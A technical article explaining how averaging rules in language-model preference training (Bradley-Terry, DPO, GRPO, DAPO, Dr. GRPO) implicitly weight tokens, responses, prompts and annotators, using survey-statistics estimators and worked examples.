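# Whose preferences count when alignment losses weight tokens, responses, prompts and annotators differently

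## How averaging a training loss gives some judgments more weight

In preference training, developers adjust a large language model toward responses that people judge to be better. This comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and usually after some further training on examples of good answers. The training data consist of comparisons, in which a person, called an annotator or labeler, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's scores contradict the annotator's choice and low when they match it. The program then changes the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the losses.

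An optimizer minimizes a single number, but a dataset yields many thousands of losses. The rule that combines them is called the reduction, and it is usually a sum or a mean. It attracts little attention, and in example code in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) it is a `.mean()` at the end of one line. But the reduction determines how much each judgment counts. A person who made most of the comparisons has most of the influence if the mean is taken over comparisons, but only the same influence as anyone else if it is taken over people. The implicit weight of a token, response, prompt or annotator is the share of the total loss that the reduction gives it. Every reduction sets these weights, whether or not the developers considered them.

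### The layers of preference data

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A response is made up of tokens, and a comparison pairs two responses. Comparisons are grouped by prompt, and both prompts and comparisons are grouped by the annotators who worked on them.

The number of tokens per response, comparisons per prompt and prompts per annotator all vary. One response may have 30 tokens and another 3,000. Ranking four responses to a prompt produces six pairwise comparisons, while ranking two produces only one. A full-time annotator labels far more prompts than someone who stops after an afternoon. If none of these counts varied, averaging over tokens, prompts or annotators would give the same result.

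The layers don't nest perfectly in practice, since two annotators may judge the same prompt. A bigger problem is that the data often omit the top layer, the annotator. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training methods combine people's judgments, describes the standard dataset as a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the response an annotator preferred and the response they rejected. No field identifies the annotator, so nobody can weight data in this form by annotator afterward. The survey also notes that methods that reduce everyone's preferences to a single score implicitly treat annotators as interchangeable, as if two people who disagree were giving noisy readings of one shared truth.

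According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for direct preference methods now contain synthetic preferences, in which a strong language model, rather than a person, picks the winner among other models' outputs. If a single model did all the judging, it is the only annotator, so reweighting annotators can't change anything.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Most preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

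$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. The Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice:

$$\ell_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

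A reward model is a language model that developers have modified to output such a score. They typically add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number, then train the whole model on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The trained model can score responses that no annotator has read.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts those scores to use. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the optimizer makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself from before this stage, which developers call the reference model. In symbols, training looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximizes

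$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where KL measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the reference model and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This average runs over prompts and over the model's own responses, and annotators appear nowhere in it. Whatever say each of them has, he or she gained it earlier, when the comparisons shaped $r$.

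Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known solution to the RLHF objective: the best language model for a given reward multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. They solved that equation for the reward, which gives

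$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the language model's own probabilities:

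$$\ell_i^{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x_i)}\right).$$

Tokens come back in through those probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

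$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each token in a response adds one term to its comparison, so a 300-token response contributes 300 terms and a 30-token response contributes 30. Even a method that counts comparisons therefore contains a sum over tokens.

### A mean is always a mean over some unit

All the reductions fit one formula. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on item $i$ and $w_i$ a weight of zero or more. The reduced loss is

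$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and the implicit weight of item $i$ is $w_i / \sum_j w_j$. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant changes nothing. For that reason it hardly matters here that Halpern and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry loss as a plain sum over comparisons, while Rafailov and colleagues write it as an average. In a dataset of $N$ comparisons, each one has a share of $1/N$ either way.

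The weights in a mean loss depend on the unit being averaged. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and another has 300. A token-mean adds up the losses of all 400 tokens and divides by 400, so the longer response gets three quarters of the total weight. A sequence-mean averages within each response first, so each response gets half. A programmer could fairly call either one "the mean loss", and reinforcement learning methods for language models differ in which they use.

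Averaging over comparisons also gives more weight to annotators who supply more of them. Suppose that, of 100 comparisons, one annotator supplies 90 and two others supply 5 each. Comparison-equal weighting sets every $w_i$ to 1. Annotator-equal weighting sets $w_i$ to 1 divided by the number of comparisons that annotator supplied, which is 1/90 for each of the first annotator's comparisons and 1/5 for each of the others'.

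| Annotator | Comparisons | Share under comparison-equal weighting | Share under annotator-equal weighting | Share of one comparison under annotator-equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90% | 33.3% | 0.37% |
| B | 5 | 5% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| C | 5 | 5% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

Comparison-equal weighting gives more influence to annotators who judge more comparisons. Annotator-equal weighting gives each person the same influence, but it makes one of B's judgments count 18 times as much as one of A's. It also makes two thirds of the average depend on the ten comparisons from B and C, so a careless click by either of them does more damage.

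The reduced loss equals the expected loss of a single random draw in which item $i$ has probability $w_i / \sum_j w_j$. Comparison-equal weighting is equivalent to drawing one of the 100 comparisons at random, whereas annotator-equal weighting is equivalent to drawing an annotator at random and then one of that person's comparisons. Survey statisticians have worked with such draws for decades, and they begin by asking which quantity the average is supposed to estimate.

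The choice of weighting can reverse which response scores higher, even when the data are the same. Suppose all 100 comparisons concern the same two responses, one brief and one long. A makes 90 of the comparisons and always picks the brief response, while B and C always pick the long one. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the weighted share of the votes. Under comparison-equal weighting, the brief response wins with probability 0.9, and its score is higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Under annotator-equal weighting, it wins with probability one third, and its score is lower by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

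Later training can enlarge such a gap. Halpern and colleagues warn that even a small difference in reward can move a lot of probability when optimization is strong. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective turns a reward gap of 0.69 into a thousandfold change in the odds between the two responses.

The answer flips because A disagrees with B and C; if all three had liked the brief response, both rules would have given the same answer. Weights matter to the extent that prolific annotators judge differently from the rest. In a real case from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the choice of weights barely mattered. The paper reports an average difference within each category of cases, first with every pair counting equally and then with every annotator counting equally, so that a person with $k$ cases in a category had a weight of $1/k$ on each. The two averages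 differed by less than one point in each category. Although these are summary statistics and not training losses, the arithmetic is the same.

How much a comparison changes the model also depends on how well the model already predicts it. Lambert describes DPO as treating every pair with equal weight, which is true of its loss. But training updates the parameters using the gradient of the loss, and Rafailov and colleagues showed that in the gradient each comparison carries an extra factor, $\sigma(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+))$, where $\hat r$ is the reward implied by the language model's own probabilities. When they removed this factor in an experiment, the model could degenerate. The factor is about 0.88 for a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 2 and about 0.12 for a pair it ranks correctly by the same margin, so the wrongly ranked pair has about seven times as much weight.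 An annotator whose choices the model already predicts well therefore has less influence at that point in training than their share of the loss suggests. The weights $w_i$ multiply this factor.

Some researchers choose the weights openly. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability, scores each comparison by how strongly the reliable annotators agree on it, and multiplies the comparison's DPO loss by that score. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies data weighting to reward models because preference data are noisy, come from many sources and are often labeled by language models. Openly chosen weights also need justification. Giving less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree makes sense if the disagreement is error, but if it reflects different values, the questions that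 divide people most have the least influence on the model.

### Who is present, how much each counts, and how conflict is settled

The weights $w_i$ determine only how much each person in the data counts. This is easy to confuse with two separate questions, who is in the data and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

Weighting cannot add the preferences of people who contributed no comparisons. If no annotator was over 70, for example, no choice of weights will give that age group a say. Halpern and colleagues point out that a preference model has to generalize from the annotators in the sample to a broader population of users, just as it has to generalize to new prompts and responses. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that who should be in the sample depends on the annotators' role. If annotators merely extend the designers' own judgment to new cases,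 designers should pick the people most likely to reproduce that judgment. If annotators have authority as representatives of the public, designers should draw them at random or otherwise make the group representative.

Coyne lists selecting annotators and aggregating their judgments as separate design decisions. An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). It does not list how much each person counts as a separate decision, so that has to fall under aggregation. In training, it should be treated separately, because changing how the loss is averaged can change how much each person counts even when the people and the method of combining their views stay the same.

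Even when the weights stay the same, the method of combining judgments can change the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) shows that different voting rules can produce different group results from the same voters' rankings. The same can happen if the three annotators from the table each get an equal vote on the brief and the long response. If the developers train on the vote shares, two thirds to one third, the long response gets a modest score lead of 0.69. If they instead take a majority vote first and train on the winner, as Halpern and colleagues report many prominent projects do, every label favors the long response. A's objection is then missing from the data, and the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as long as the gap between the two scores grows.

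## What survey statistics says about weighting clustered data

Survey statisticians decide what an average should measure before deciding how to compute it. The quantity they want to measure is the estimand. An estimator is a method for approximating that quantity from data, and an estimate is the number the method returns. The same estimator can be unbiased for one estimand, meaning that it gives the right value on average over repeated samples, but far off for another.

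For example, suppose ten annotators choose between a concise response and a long one in every comparison. Two prolific annotators give 40 comparisons each and favor the concise response 80 percent of the time. Eight occasional annotators give 10 each and favor it 30 percent of the time.

| Annotators | Comparisons each | Comparisons in total | Concise response wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
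| 2 prolific | 40 | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| 8 occasional | 10 | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| All 10 | | 160 | 88 | |

Under comparison-equal weighting, the concise response wins 88 of 160 comparisons, or 55 percent. Annotator-equal weighting averages the ten annotators' rates, which gives $(2 \times 0.8 + 8 \times 0.3)/10$, or 40 percent, so the majority now favors the long response. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would score the concise response 0.20 higher than the long one under the first weighting and 0.41 lower under the second.

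Both percentages are correct. The concise response won 55 percent of the comparisons, and the average annotator picks it 40 percent of the time. Whether either figure is biased depends on which of these two quantities someone wants to estimate.

### Two estimands from medical trials

Medical statisticians know this problem from cluster-randomized trials, in which researchers assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment instead of assigning individuals. A cluster is a group of observations that belong together, such as the patients of one hospital. Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, define two averages of the treatment effect. Let $\beta_j$ be the average effect in cluster $j$, $n_j$ the number of participants there and $M$ the number of clusters. For a difference in means or proportions,

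$$\Delta_{\text{participant-average}} = \frac{\sum_j n_j \beta_j}{\sum_j n_j}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{cluster-average}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \beta_j.$$

The first gives every participant the same weight, and the second gives every cluster the same weight.

The names "participant-average" and "cluster-average" can mislead when applied to preference data. In a trial, the clusters are hospitals and their members are people, but in preference data the clusters are annotators and their members are comparisons. The participant-average therefore corresponds to comparison-equal weighting, and the cluster-average to annotator-equal weighting.

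Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) give a small medical example in *CRT-Estimands Framework*. Two clusters of 10 people have a treatment effect of 5 each, and two clusters of 100 people have an effect of 1 each. The average effect is 1.4 over individuals and 3 over clusters. The framework is consensus guidance for trials, developed through a three-round survey of 73 participants and an expert meeting. It includes the weighting in the estimand's definition, so investigators have to state it along with the population and the outcome. They deliberately give no advice on which weighting to choose.

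In *Saturation in G*, Lee, Harhay and Li (2026) suggest using the individual average for outcomes such as mortality, where researchers care about the average person, and the cluster average where the outcome captures how clusters behave. If that advice carries over to preference data, annotator-equal weighting suits a developer who wants to know what people prefer, since a taste for concise answers belongs to the person who makes the comparisons. Comparison-equal weighting suits a developer who cares about the average use of the model, provided that people who label more also use it more, but there is no particular reason to expect this on a labeling platform.

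### When the size of a cluster carries information

The two averages are equal if all clusters have the same size or if cluster size is unrelated to the members' outcomes. They differ when cluster size is related to those outcomes, which is called informative cluster size.

The gap has a simple formula. Let $N$ be the number of comparisons from a randomly chosen annotator and $\bar Y$ that annotator's rate of picking the concise response. Comparison-equal weighting targets $E[N\bar Y]/E[N]$, and annotator-equal weighting targets $E[\bar Y]$. Subtracting one from the other gives

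$$\frac{E[N\bar Y]}{E[N]} - E[\bar Y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N, \bar Y)}{E[N]}.$$

For the ten annotators, the covariance is 2.4 and the mean number of comparisons is 16. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.15, the 15-point gap between 55 and 40 percent. *On the Interplay Between Exposure Misclassification and Informative Cluster Size* (2019) gives the corresponding targets for regression models, and the same condition determines whether those targets are equal.

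Much of the theory grew out of health data. In *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014) give the example of dental patients, who tend to have worse dental health the fewer teeth they have left. An average over teeth therefore makes dental health look better than an average over patients does. Seaman et al. describe the first as inference about all members and the second as inference about typical members, where a typical member is drawn at random from a randomly chosen cluster.

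Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001), in *Within-cluster resampling*, turned that description into a procedure. With preference data, an analyst would draw one comparison at random from each of the ten annotators, compute the share that the concise response wins, and repeat this many times. The average share approaches 40 percent because each annotator contributes exactly one comparison to every draw. Two years later, other statisticians showed that weighting each observation by one over its cluster's size gives the same answer in large samples, without resampling. *Estimating marginal association between paired outcomes in clustered data* (2026) explains the link in a related setting, where the weighted equation the analyst solves is the average of the resampled data's equations over all possible draws.

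The choice can change what a trial appears to show. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* re-analysed a published trial and found an odds ratio of 1.65 when participants counted equally (p = 0.04) and 1.38 when clusters did (p = 0.17). Only the first result is statistically significant by the usual threshold.

Odds ratios also require a choice between pooling everyone and summarizing each cluster first. This choice affects preference training too, because the score difference in a Bradley-Terry model is the logarithm of the odds. In the example, pooling all 160 comparisons gives log-odds of 0.20, while averaging each annotator's log-odds, weighted by the number of comparisons, gives 0.27. A reward model trained without annotator identities can only fit the pooled version.

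Researchers often don't state their estimand. The review *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* found 11 trials that used methods able to target one average or the other, but in none did the researchers clearly state which they wanted to estimate. Only three trials in the whole review reported the size of each cluster. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (Bugni, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed five years of cluster experiments in one economics journal and found that as many as a third used analyses that are not guaranteed to recover either average. This is because researchers often sample only some of the people in each cluster, so a plain difference in means weights clusters by the number sampled, which may match neither their true size nor an equal share. Weighting annotators by their comparison counts in preference data has the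 same problem, because how much a person labels may not be proportional to how much they use the model.

### Inclusion probabilities and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator

So far the ten annotators have been the whole population. Usually they are a sample from a larger one, and a statistician then has to know how they got into it. The inclusion probability $\pi_i$ is the chance that unit $i$ enters the sample. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed dividing each sampled value by this probability. To estimate the total of some quantity $y$ over a population of $N$ units from a sample $S$, one computes

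$$\hat Y_{\text{HT}} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

A person with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times, once for themselves and four times for people the sample missed.

To see that this estimator is unbiased, let $\epsilon_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is in the sample and 0 otherwise. The estimator is then a sum over the whole population, $\sum_i \epsilon_i y_i/\pi_i$, in which only the $\epsilon_i$ are random. The expected value of $\epsilon_i$ is $\pi_i$, which cancels the $\pi_i$ in the denominator and leaves the true total, $\sum_i y_i$. This holds whatever the values $y_i$ are and however they relate to the chances of selection. Every $\pi_i$ must be known, and it must be above zero because weighting cannot account for people who have no chance of being sampled.

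Labeling platforms rarely know the chance that a particular person signs up, so analysts have to estimate it or adjust the pool to match known shares of the population (post-stratification). Dividing by an annotator's number of comparisons corrects for differences in how much annotators labeled, but not for who joined the pool.

### The Hájek estimator and its bias

Dividing the Horvitz-Thompson total by the population size $N$ gives an estimate of the mean. The Hájek estimator divides instead by an estimate of the population size, which is the sum of the weights in the sample:

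$$\hat\mu_{\text{HT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}, \qquad \hat\mu_{\text{Hájek}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \in S} 1/\pi_i}.$$

The Hájek form is the weighted mean from the first section, with $w_i = 1/\pi_i$. Its denominator can change from one sample to the next, which causes the bias.

Suppose a developer can afford only two of the ten annotators, draws one of the 45 possible pairs at random and collects all the comparisons from that pair. The estimand is the comparison-average over all ten annotators, which is 55 percent. Every annotator, and so every comparison, has an inclusion probability of one fifth.

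| Annotators drawn | Number of pairs | Horvitz-Thompson mean | Hájek mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prolific | 1 | 200% | 80% |
| One of each | 16 | 109% | 70% |
| Two occasional | 28 | 19% | 30% |
| Average over all 45 pairs | | 55% | 45% |

The Horvitz-Thompson mean is exactly right on average, but some of its estimates are impossible, such as a response winning 200 percent of its comparisons. The Hájek mean always gives a possible value and is the better estimate here, even though it is almost 10 points too low on average. Its root mean squared error is 22 points, compared with 48 for Horvitz-Thompson.

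To see where the 10 points go, write the Hájek mean as $u/v$, where $u$ is the number of wins for the concise response in the sample and $v$ the number of comparisons. The definition of covariance gives

$$E\left[\frac{u}{v}\right] = \frac{E[u]}{E[v]} - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u/v,\, v)}{E[v]}.$$

The first term on the right is the target, 55 percent. The second is the bias, which is nonzero because samples with a prolific annotator have both a higher share for the concise response and more comparisons. Each of the 45 samples is equally likely, so the average gives large samples the same weight as small ones. *Design-Based Ratio Estimators and Central Limit Theorems for Clustered, Blocked RCTs* (2020) traces the formula to Hartley and Ross (1954) and notes that the bias depends on how cluster size varies with outcomes and on how variable the sizes are. The bias disappears when all clusters are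 the same size.

Drawing more annotators reduces the bias. If the developer draws five of the ten, the Hájek mean averages 52 percent, and with all ten it is exactly 55. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) proves that, for independent draws, the bias shrinks in proportion to one over the expected sample size. Random error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so in large samples the bias is smaller than the random error. But the relevant sample size is the number of clusters, here the annotators. Middleton and Aronow (2015), in *Unbiased Estimation of the Average Treatment Effect in Cluster-Randomized Experiments*, point out that the bias of common estimators remains even as the number of units within each cluster grows. If each annotator in the example gave ten times as many comparisons, the Hájek mean from two annotators would still average 45 percent.

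The annotator-equal mean has no such bias when each annotator has an equal chance of being drawn, because its denominator is the number of annotators drawn, which is fixed. Its average over the 45 pairs is exactly 40 percent. It is therefore unbiased as an estimate of the annotator-average, but it misses the comparison-average by 15 points on average, no matter how many annotators the developer draws.

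The Hájek mean usually has a smaller error than the Horvitz-Thompson mean because a large weight enters its denominator as well as its numerator. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives an extreme example. Ten units all have the value 1. Nine have an even chance of entering the sample, and one has a chance of 1 in 100,000. When the sample contains four of the nine, the Horvitz-Thompson mean is 0.8. If the sample also includes the rare unit, the numerator grows by 100,000 while the denominator stays at 10, and the estimate jumps to about 10,000. The Hájek mean is 1 in both cases.

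Khan and Ugander also derive the large-sample variances for units sampled independently. The Horvitz-Thompson variance depends on the average of $\frac{1-p}{p}Y^2$, where $p$ is a unit's inclusion probability and $Y$ its value, and the Hájek variance depends on the average of $\frac{1-p}{p}(Y-\mu)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean. Values usually lie closer to their mean than to zero, which favors Hájek. Horvitz-Thompson does better when units with large values also have large inclusion probabilities, because $Y/p$ is then nearly the same for every unit. Their own estimator chooses its denominator from the data, and in large samples its variance is never larger than that of either Horvitz-Thompson or Hájek.

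Ratio bias also arises when a training program divides the loss by a count that varies between minibatches, the small groups of examples it processes at each step.

### What equal voice costs in precision

Unequal weights normally make an average less precise, because a few heavily weighted observations contribute much of the noise. This is the usual statistical objection to annotator-equal weighting, which in the example counts one comparison from an occasional annotator four times as much as one from a prolific annotator.

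Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the same number of observations were independent and equally weighted. Dividing the actual number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a formula with one factor for unequal weights and another for clustering:

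$$\text{deff} = \frac{n\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2} \times \big[1 + (b^* - 1)\rho\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons and $w_i$ the weight on comparison $i$. The within-annotator correlation $\rho$ measures how much more alike two comparisons by the same person are than two by different people. $b^*$ is a weighted average of the cluster sizes. It equals the sum of the squares of each annotator's total weight, divided by $\sum_i w_i^2$.

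Setting $\rho = 0$ first isolates the effect of the weights. Under annotator-equal weighting, 80 comparisons have a weight of 1/40 and 80 have a weight of 1/10. The weights add up to 10 and their squares to 0.85, so the effective sample size is $10^2/0.85$, or about 118 out of 160. Annotator-equal weighting therefore seems to lose about a quarter of the data.

With a correlation of 0.1, the order reverses.

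| | Comparison-equal | Annotator-equal |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for unequal weights | 1 | 1.36 |
| Weighted cluster size $b^*$ | 25 | 11.8 |
| Effective sample size, $\rho = 0$ | 160 | 118 |
| Effective sample size, $\rho = 0.1$ | 47 | 57 |

Comparison-equal weighting puts half of the average on two people. If those two have unusual tastes, their 80 comparisons repeat those tastes, and collecting more from them doesn't help. Annotator-equal weighting gives them a fifth of the average and spreads the rest over the other eight people. In this example, it is more precise when the correlation between answers from the same person exceeds about 0.04. At a correlation of 1, where each person always gives the same answer, its effective sample size is 10, against 6.4 for comparison-equal weighting.

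The calculation should include the correlation if the ten people stand for a larger public. If the developer wants to know only about these ten, their selection adds no sampling error, so the correlation drops out and giving them equal voice does become equivalent to losing a quarter of the data. A value of 0.1 is also rather low for this example. The ten people's rates vary enough to imply about 0.17, which would lower the effective sizes to 32 and 42.

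Kish used the plain average cluster size, which is 16 here. With $\rho = 0.1$, that would give effective sizes of 64 for comparison-equal weighting and 47 for annotator-equal weighting, wrongly ranking comparison-equal weighting higher. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derived the version with $b^*$ from a model in which all observations have the same variance and all pairs within a cluster have the same correlation. The effective sizes in the example are approximations because the variances are only roughly equal, at 0.16 for a comparison by a prolific annotator and 0.21 for one by an occasional annotator.

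Effective sample sizes this small also make the flip weak evidence about a larger public. With $\rho = 0.1$, the standard error is about 7 percentage points under either rule, so neither 55 percent nor 40 percent is clearly different from one half. A developer who treated the 160 comparisons as independent would calculate a standard error of 4 points, which is too small.

Weights can also be chosen to maximize precision. For a given correlation, the most precise weighted average gives each annotator a weight proportional to $n_j/(1 + (n_j - 1)\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a prolific annotator counts about 1.6 times as much as an occasional one, compared with equally under annotator-equal weighting and four times as much when every comparison has equal weight. The effective sample size is 58, only slightly above the 57 from annotator-equal weighting, and the estimate becomes 44 percent. This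 estimate is neither the share of comparisons nor the average annotator's rate, and it would change with the correlation even if every annotator's answers stayed the same.

Standard software uses weights of this kind by default when it fits a mixed-effects model, which treats each cluster as having its own random offset from a common mean. Lee and colleagues report that when treatment effects vary with cluster size, such a model in general estimates neither the individual average nor the cluster average. The commentary *Estimands in cluster trials* similarly warns that weights that preserve efficiency can bias analyses of cluster means. Mixed-effects models were still the most common choice in the review of trials, which found them in 34 trials (47 percent). Precision is a good reason to prefer one estimator over another when both target the same estimand, but it can't settle whether that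 estimand should be an average over people or over comparisons.

### Sampling when the loss is on pairs

The classical formulas apply to values attached to single units, such as one person's income. A preference loss is attached to a pair of responses, and the same response can appear in several pairs. *Doing well with less!* (Davy, Clémençon and Laclau, 2026) extends survey sampling to losses on pairs. A dataset of $N$ items has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, often too many to compute the loss on all of them, so the problem is choosing which pairs to sample.

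An analyst can sample items and use every pair among them, or sample pairs directly. Both methods give an unbiased estimate of the total loss if the analyst divides each pair's loss by the probability that the pair enters the sample. When items enter independently with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, that probability is $p_i p_j$. But sampling items produces groups of pairs that share an item, and if that item is unusual, all of its pairs are unusual together. This adds a term to the variance, much as a shared annotator does.

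Davy and colleagues prove that, when draws are independent and the expected number of pairs is the same, no way of sampling items can do better than the best way of sampling pairs. In their experiments, even uniform sampling of pairs cut the variance relative to sampling items, by a factor of 42 on a ranking loss for films, 40 on a graph dataset and 77 on face images. They then used an easily computed proxy to estimate which pairs would have a large loss, and gave those pairs a higher chance of selection. This reduced the variance by a further factor of 3 to 4 on the film data, where the correlation between proxy and loss was 0.51, and by 1.2 to 2.5 on the face images, where it was 0.16.

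The results suggest that a developer with a fixed labeling budget should spread comparisons over many responses instead of comparing a few responses in every combination, but the experiments did not test this on human preferences between language model responses. They also treated computing the loss on a pair as the main constraint, whereas in preference data it is often the annotator's time, and reading a new response takes longer than reusing one already read. The theory also doesn't include annotators, whose repeated judgments would add a second source of clustering.

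In their training experiments, Davy and colleagues compared their method with one that favored difficult pairs without correcting for it. With a budget of 2,000 pairs per pass, training on properly weighted samples approached the loss of training on all pairs, while the uncorrected method stalled at a higher loss. A developer who keeps only the comparisons that a model gets wrong and then takes a plain mean changes the estimand in the same way. Dividing by the inclusion probabilities would restore the original estimand, but only if every comparison had some chance of being kept.

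## How response length becomes weight in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses it learns from, unlike in a survey, where the data exist before anyone weights them. These responses often get longer or shorter during training, so a weight that depends on length changes as the model does.

Most of the evidence about such weights comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each response in place of a reward model. A math answer, for example, earns 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ responses. Each response gets an advantage $A_i$, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, so correct responses have positive advantages and incorrect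 ones have negative advantages. (GRPO also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which mainly affects how much each prompt counts.)

Every token in response $i$ has the same advantage, $A_i$. The loss on token $t$, written $\ell_{i,t}$, is $-A_i$ times the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated the response. The training program clips this ratio to limit how much one batch can change the model. It then combines the token losses into one number.

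### Three reductions and the weight of one token

GRPO uses a sequence-mean, which *DAPO* (2025) replaced with a token-mean. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which adds up the token losses and divides by a constant $M$, such as the maximum response length. Let $T_i$ be the number of tokens in response $i$.

| Method | Loss for one group | Weight of one token in response $i$ |
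|---|---|---|
| GRPO (sequence-mean) | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | $\frac{1}{G\,T_i}$ |
| DAPO (token-mean) | $\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | $\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}$ |
| Dr. GRPO (constant divisor) | $\frac{1}{G M}\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | $\frac{1}{G M}$ |

Suppose a group has four responses, two correct and two incorrect, and $M$ is 1,000. The last three columns give one token's weight, in ten-thousandths.

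| Response | Tokens | Correct | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Yes | 25 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| B | 300 | Yes | 8.3 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| C | 400 | No | 6.25 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| D | 800 | No | 3.1 | 6.25 | 2.5 |

Under GRPO, a token in A counts eight times as much as a token in D, while DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight all tokens in the group equally.

Researchers disagree about whether Dr. GRPO is a separate rule from DAPO. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) groups the two as "token aggregation". *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves Dr. GRPO out of its experiments because it differs from DAPO only by a factor that is constant within a group. But *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls Dr. GRPO unbiased and DAPO biased. The papers disagree because they compare the methods at different levels. The two methods have the same relative weights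 within a group but not across groups or batches, because DAPO divides by the number of tokens the model happened to write, while Dr. GRPO divides by a constant. This makes DAPO a ratio estimator, with the same kind of bias as the Hájek mean.

The size of $M$ matters little with AdamW, the usual optimizer, because it rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves AdamW's updates unchanged, provided the loss has no extra penalty term and a small stabilizing constant is negligible. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant scales the gradient in the same way.

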